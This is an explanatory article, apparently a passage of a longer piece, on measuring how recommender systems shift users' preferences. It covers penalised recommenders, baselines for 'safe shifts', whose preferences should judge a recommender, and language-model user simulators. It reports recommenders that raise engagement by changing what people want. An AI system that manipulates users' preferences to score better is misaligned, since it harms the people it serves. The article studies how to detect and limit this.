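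The penalised systems were trained on the combined score, so it is expected that they do best on it. The result shows that a penalty can reduce how much a recommender shifts its users' preferences, if the system can calculate those preferences. A higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean that people are better off.

### How good was the learned model?

A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so it would have to use the learned model both to train a penalised recommender and to score it. Carroll and colleagues tried this too. They trained long-horizon systems on the original simulated users and on the learned model of them, then compared the model's estimate of each system's combined score with the true figure:

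| Long-horizon system | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the original users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the original users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model's estimates were too favourable to both unpenalised systems. For the system trained on the original users, the model underestimated how much the system had changed people. Judged by the preferences people would have had under a random recommender, the items they chose were worth −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. The model also estimated engagement at 5.58 instead of 7.49, so it underestimated how much the system gained from the change.

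The model still ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, but this was an easy test because the penalised systems' true scores were more than twice as high. It ranked the two penalised systems in the wrong order, though their scores differed by only about half a point. Its 2.58-point error on the first unpenalised system is more than three-quarters of the 3.36-point gap between the myopic and long-horizon systems. A model with errors this large might identify an extreme recommender, but it could easily misjudge two ordinary candidates.

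The most encouraging result is that a penalised system trained only on the learned model did almost as well (15.52) as one trained on the users themselves. A company with a model this good could therefore train a recommender without experimenting on people.

Real users would be harder to model than the simulated ones, whose choices followed a rule that the network was given, at least approximately. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change partly through beliefs about the world, and capturing this might take far more data, and more varied data. They also chose a setting in which long-horizon training's incentive to shift preferences would affect the recommender's behaviour, and they say that not every real setting will be like this.

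### Changed compared with what?

To say that a recommender has shifted someone's preferences, an evaluator needs a baseline, meaning the preferences to compare hers with. Carroll and colleagues call changes that they are willing to trust "safe shifts". They treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. Their distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

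In the example above, a crime story adds $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ to the distance from the reader's initial preferences. The formula covers only the items she chose, so a new taste for items the recommender never shows her would not count.

Initial preferences are the simplest baseline, and the researchers call them "very crude". By this standard, a reader who has learned to enjoy long investigative reports has shifted as much as one who has developed a craving for crime stories. A recommender trained only to minimise the distance from initial preferences would try to keep people's tastes from developing at all, which is also a form of influence, and one that few people would ask for. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied how a recommender could choose items so that a user's preferences stay roughly where they began.

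The backward-looking network can estimate a reader's tastes at the start of her log, but by then years of using other apps may already have changed them.

The other baseline allows for natural change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could look through all the available content herself and had full control over how her tastes developed. No such person exists, so they use a random recommender, which at least has no objective to optimise.

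But a random feed still influences people. If 60% of the stories that publishers supply are about crime, a random news feed will be 60% crime, and the drift it causes will count as natural. A random feed may also convince readers that the app has little worth reading. Few people would put up with such a feed for months, so a platform would have little data on its long-run effects and would have to rely on the model's extrapolation. Tastes can also change for the worse without a recommender.

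The two baselines can also conflict. In the simulation, the unpenalised systems pushed preferences in the opposite direction from their drift under the random recommender. A recommender that kept everyone's preferences exactly where they started would have looked perfect when measured against those starting preferences, but not when measured against the drift under the random recommender.

*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) uses a third baseline, in which users pick items from the catalogue themselves, without a recommender. These users prefer items close to their own tastes but know each item's features only roughly. This is more like browsing in a bookshop than reading a random feed. But nobody can browse billions of items unless something puts them in order, so this baseline is also hypothetical on a large platform.

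### Whose preferences should judge?

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the change is acceptable. The reader who joined for science and now prefers crime has worse reading than before if we judge by her old tastes, but is well served if we judge by her new ones. Judging by her new tastes lets a recommender succeed by giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy, while judging by her old ones makes no allowance for her outgrowing them.

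In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when the preferences used to judge it can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

A cautious rule would allow only changes that a person would approve of both before and after. This would stop the recommender from turning the science reader towards crime if she would have objected beforehand. But it would also stop it from introducing investigative reports to someone who thinks she hates them but would later be glad of them. The combined score of 2022 avoids choosing between these standards by adding them with equal weights. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets, and the choice of weights is a value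 judgement that can't be derived from logs.

### Newer simulations

Most newer simulations track what users consume, which can change even if their preferences don't. Coppolillo and colleagues let simulated users ignore the recommendations, follow them, or choose among them by their own tastes. They simulate many possible futures for each user and record how often she moves from one item to another. In their main example, items are either harmful or neutral, and a user counts as radicalised if a large enough share of what she consumes is harmful. A user with fixed tastes could cross that line just because the recommendations changed.

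A simulation also has to follow the same users over time. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used purchase data from Amazon customers and found that the loop between recommender and user broadens what individuals buy. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used data from the same source and listening histories from the music service Last.fm, which left 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners after filtering. In their simulation, each user takes a fixed share of her choices from the recommender, which periodically retrains on the results.

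When the researchers held users' reliance on recommendations fixed and followed them over time, the variety of what they consumed fell under every recommender tested. Yet at the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could still have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. For example, heavy users of recommendations might go from buying in twelve product categories to ten, while light users go from nine to seven. Both groups have narrowed, but comparing them only at the end would suggest that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

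It is less clear that the recommenders caused the narrowing. Barlacchi and colleagues report that how much users relied on the recommenders mainly affected the level of variety, not how it changed over time. When simulated users choose for themselves, 80% of the options they consider are already popular, either among all users or in their own history. That rule could narrow their choices without much help from a recommender. The value they place on an item depends on its popularity, the variety of their own past choices and chance, but not on what the item is, so they have no taste for comedy or crime, for example, that could change.

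*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Moro, 2026) shows that accuracy on past data can be a poor predictor of long-run effects. The study simulated visits to restaurants and other food venues in four American metropolitan areas. More accurate algorithms separated people of different incomes more, and the most accurate left them 15–21% more segregated than they really are. Platforms usually test accuracy on past visits, which a new recommender cannot have influenced. The study again measured where people go rather than what they want.

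A model can also predict ratings well and still be slow to detect a change in someone's tastes. *A Benchmark Suite for Online Learning of Non-Stationary User Preferences* (Bunescu, 2026) compares eight algorithms that update as new data arrive. The benchmark includes synthetic users whose tastes shift, broaden or stay the same, and scores the algorithms on predicting ratings, estimating preferences and detecting changes. Algorithms that predicted ratings well did not necessarily track preferences well.

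A model can have the smaller average error and still be slower to adapt when a user's tastes change, because such changes are rare. Suppose a reader rates 200 books and her tastes change once, halfway through. One model adapts after 5 books and another after 20, and until they adapt, their predictions are off by 1.6 stars on average. If the slower model is off by 0.6 stars the rest of the time and the faster one by 0.7, the slower model has the smaller average error over all 200 books, 0.70 stars against 0.72. An evaluator who chose by average error would pick the slower model, even though it took four times as long to adapt.

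### Language models as simulated users

Researchers have also begun to use language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) describes one such design. A language model writes a first-person psychological profile of each user, based on her real past choices. The simulated user then chooses from the recommended items, keeps a memory of what happened and updates her profile. Her choices become training data for the recommender, and the cycle repeats.

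Simulating users with a language model spares the researcher from writing an equation for how preferences change, but the results then depend on the patterns of change the model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of articles about filter bubbles might simulate a filter bubble whether or not real users would behave that way.

Simulated users of this type can predict well which recommender will get more clicks. *LLMEvalRec* (Ma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simulated news readers ranked recommenders almost exactly as real evaluations did, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other simulators scored 0.4 and −0.05. The simulated results also agreed with improvements in real click-through rates. A company could use such a simulator to screen candidate recommenders, but these results don't show whether the simulated readers' tastes change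 as real readers' do.

The evidence on change is less favourable. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares how the interests of real and synthetic users changed over three months. The synthetic users came from LoCoMo, a dataset built to imitate people's long-term memory. Real users' interests drifted at an average rate of 0.63, smoothly and partly at random. Synthetic users' interests drifted at an average rate of only 0.17, staying rigid and then shifting abruptly.

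This is one synthetic dataset, and its users were not responding to a recommender. But if other simulators have the same fault, an evaluator who used them to estimate natural drift could seriously underestimate it and blame the recommender for changes that would have happened anyway.

Designers of simulated users usually assume that one setting controls what a user likes and another controls how long she keeps browsing. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that the browsing setting also affects preferences, and that researchers have rarely checked whether simulators behave as specified. An evaluator who made simulated users browse longer might see their tastes change and wrongly conclude that heavier use of the app had changed them.

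### Checking a forecast against real people

Carroll and colleagues could judge their model's forecasts because they knew what the simulated users preferred. Nobody has that information about real people, and a platform that had it would not need to infer preferences from clicks. The method is therefore circular in practice, because checking whether the model measures preferences correctly requires a correct measure of preferences. Bunescu faces the same problem in the part of the benchmark that uses real data on books. The true dates are unknown, so Bunescu uses heuristic rules to decide when a reader's preferences changed.

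An evaluator can still check whether the model predicts choices, and Carroll and colleagues argue that accurate predictions would give some confidence in it. But models that predict the same choices can imply different preferences. Under the logit rule, a reader who starts picking crime stories more often may have a stronger taste for them or may just be acting on the same taste more consistently. The estimated shift from her initial preferences would be large under the first assumption and zero under the second, so the penalty for the recommender would differ too.

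A harder test would use a recommender that the model had never seen. The company would forecast its effects, run it for several months on a random group, and compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast would ideally cover how the group will respond to a fixed set of stories, what they will say in a survey, and how much money they would want to give up crime stories. These measure preferences only indirectly, but a model that is wrong about people's preferences is less likely to get all three right. Forecasting only clicks in the group's ordinary feed would not be enough, because a model could get those right just by predicting what the recommender will show.

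Testing the model's forecast on real users exposes them to the new recommender for months, which the forecast was meant to avoid. A company could instead test the model on past recommenders and then trust it for the next one, which would be reasonable if the next one is similar. But the model is most needed for a recommender that would change people in ways no earlier one has. In the 2022 simulation, the model's largest errors were on the two systems that moved users furthest from their initial preferences.
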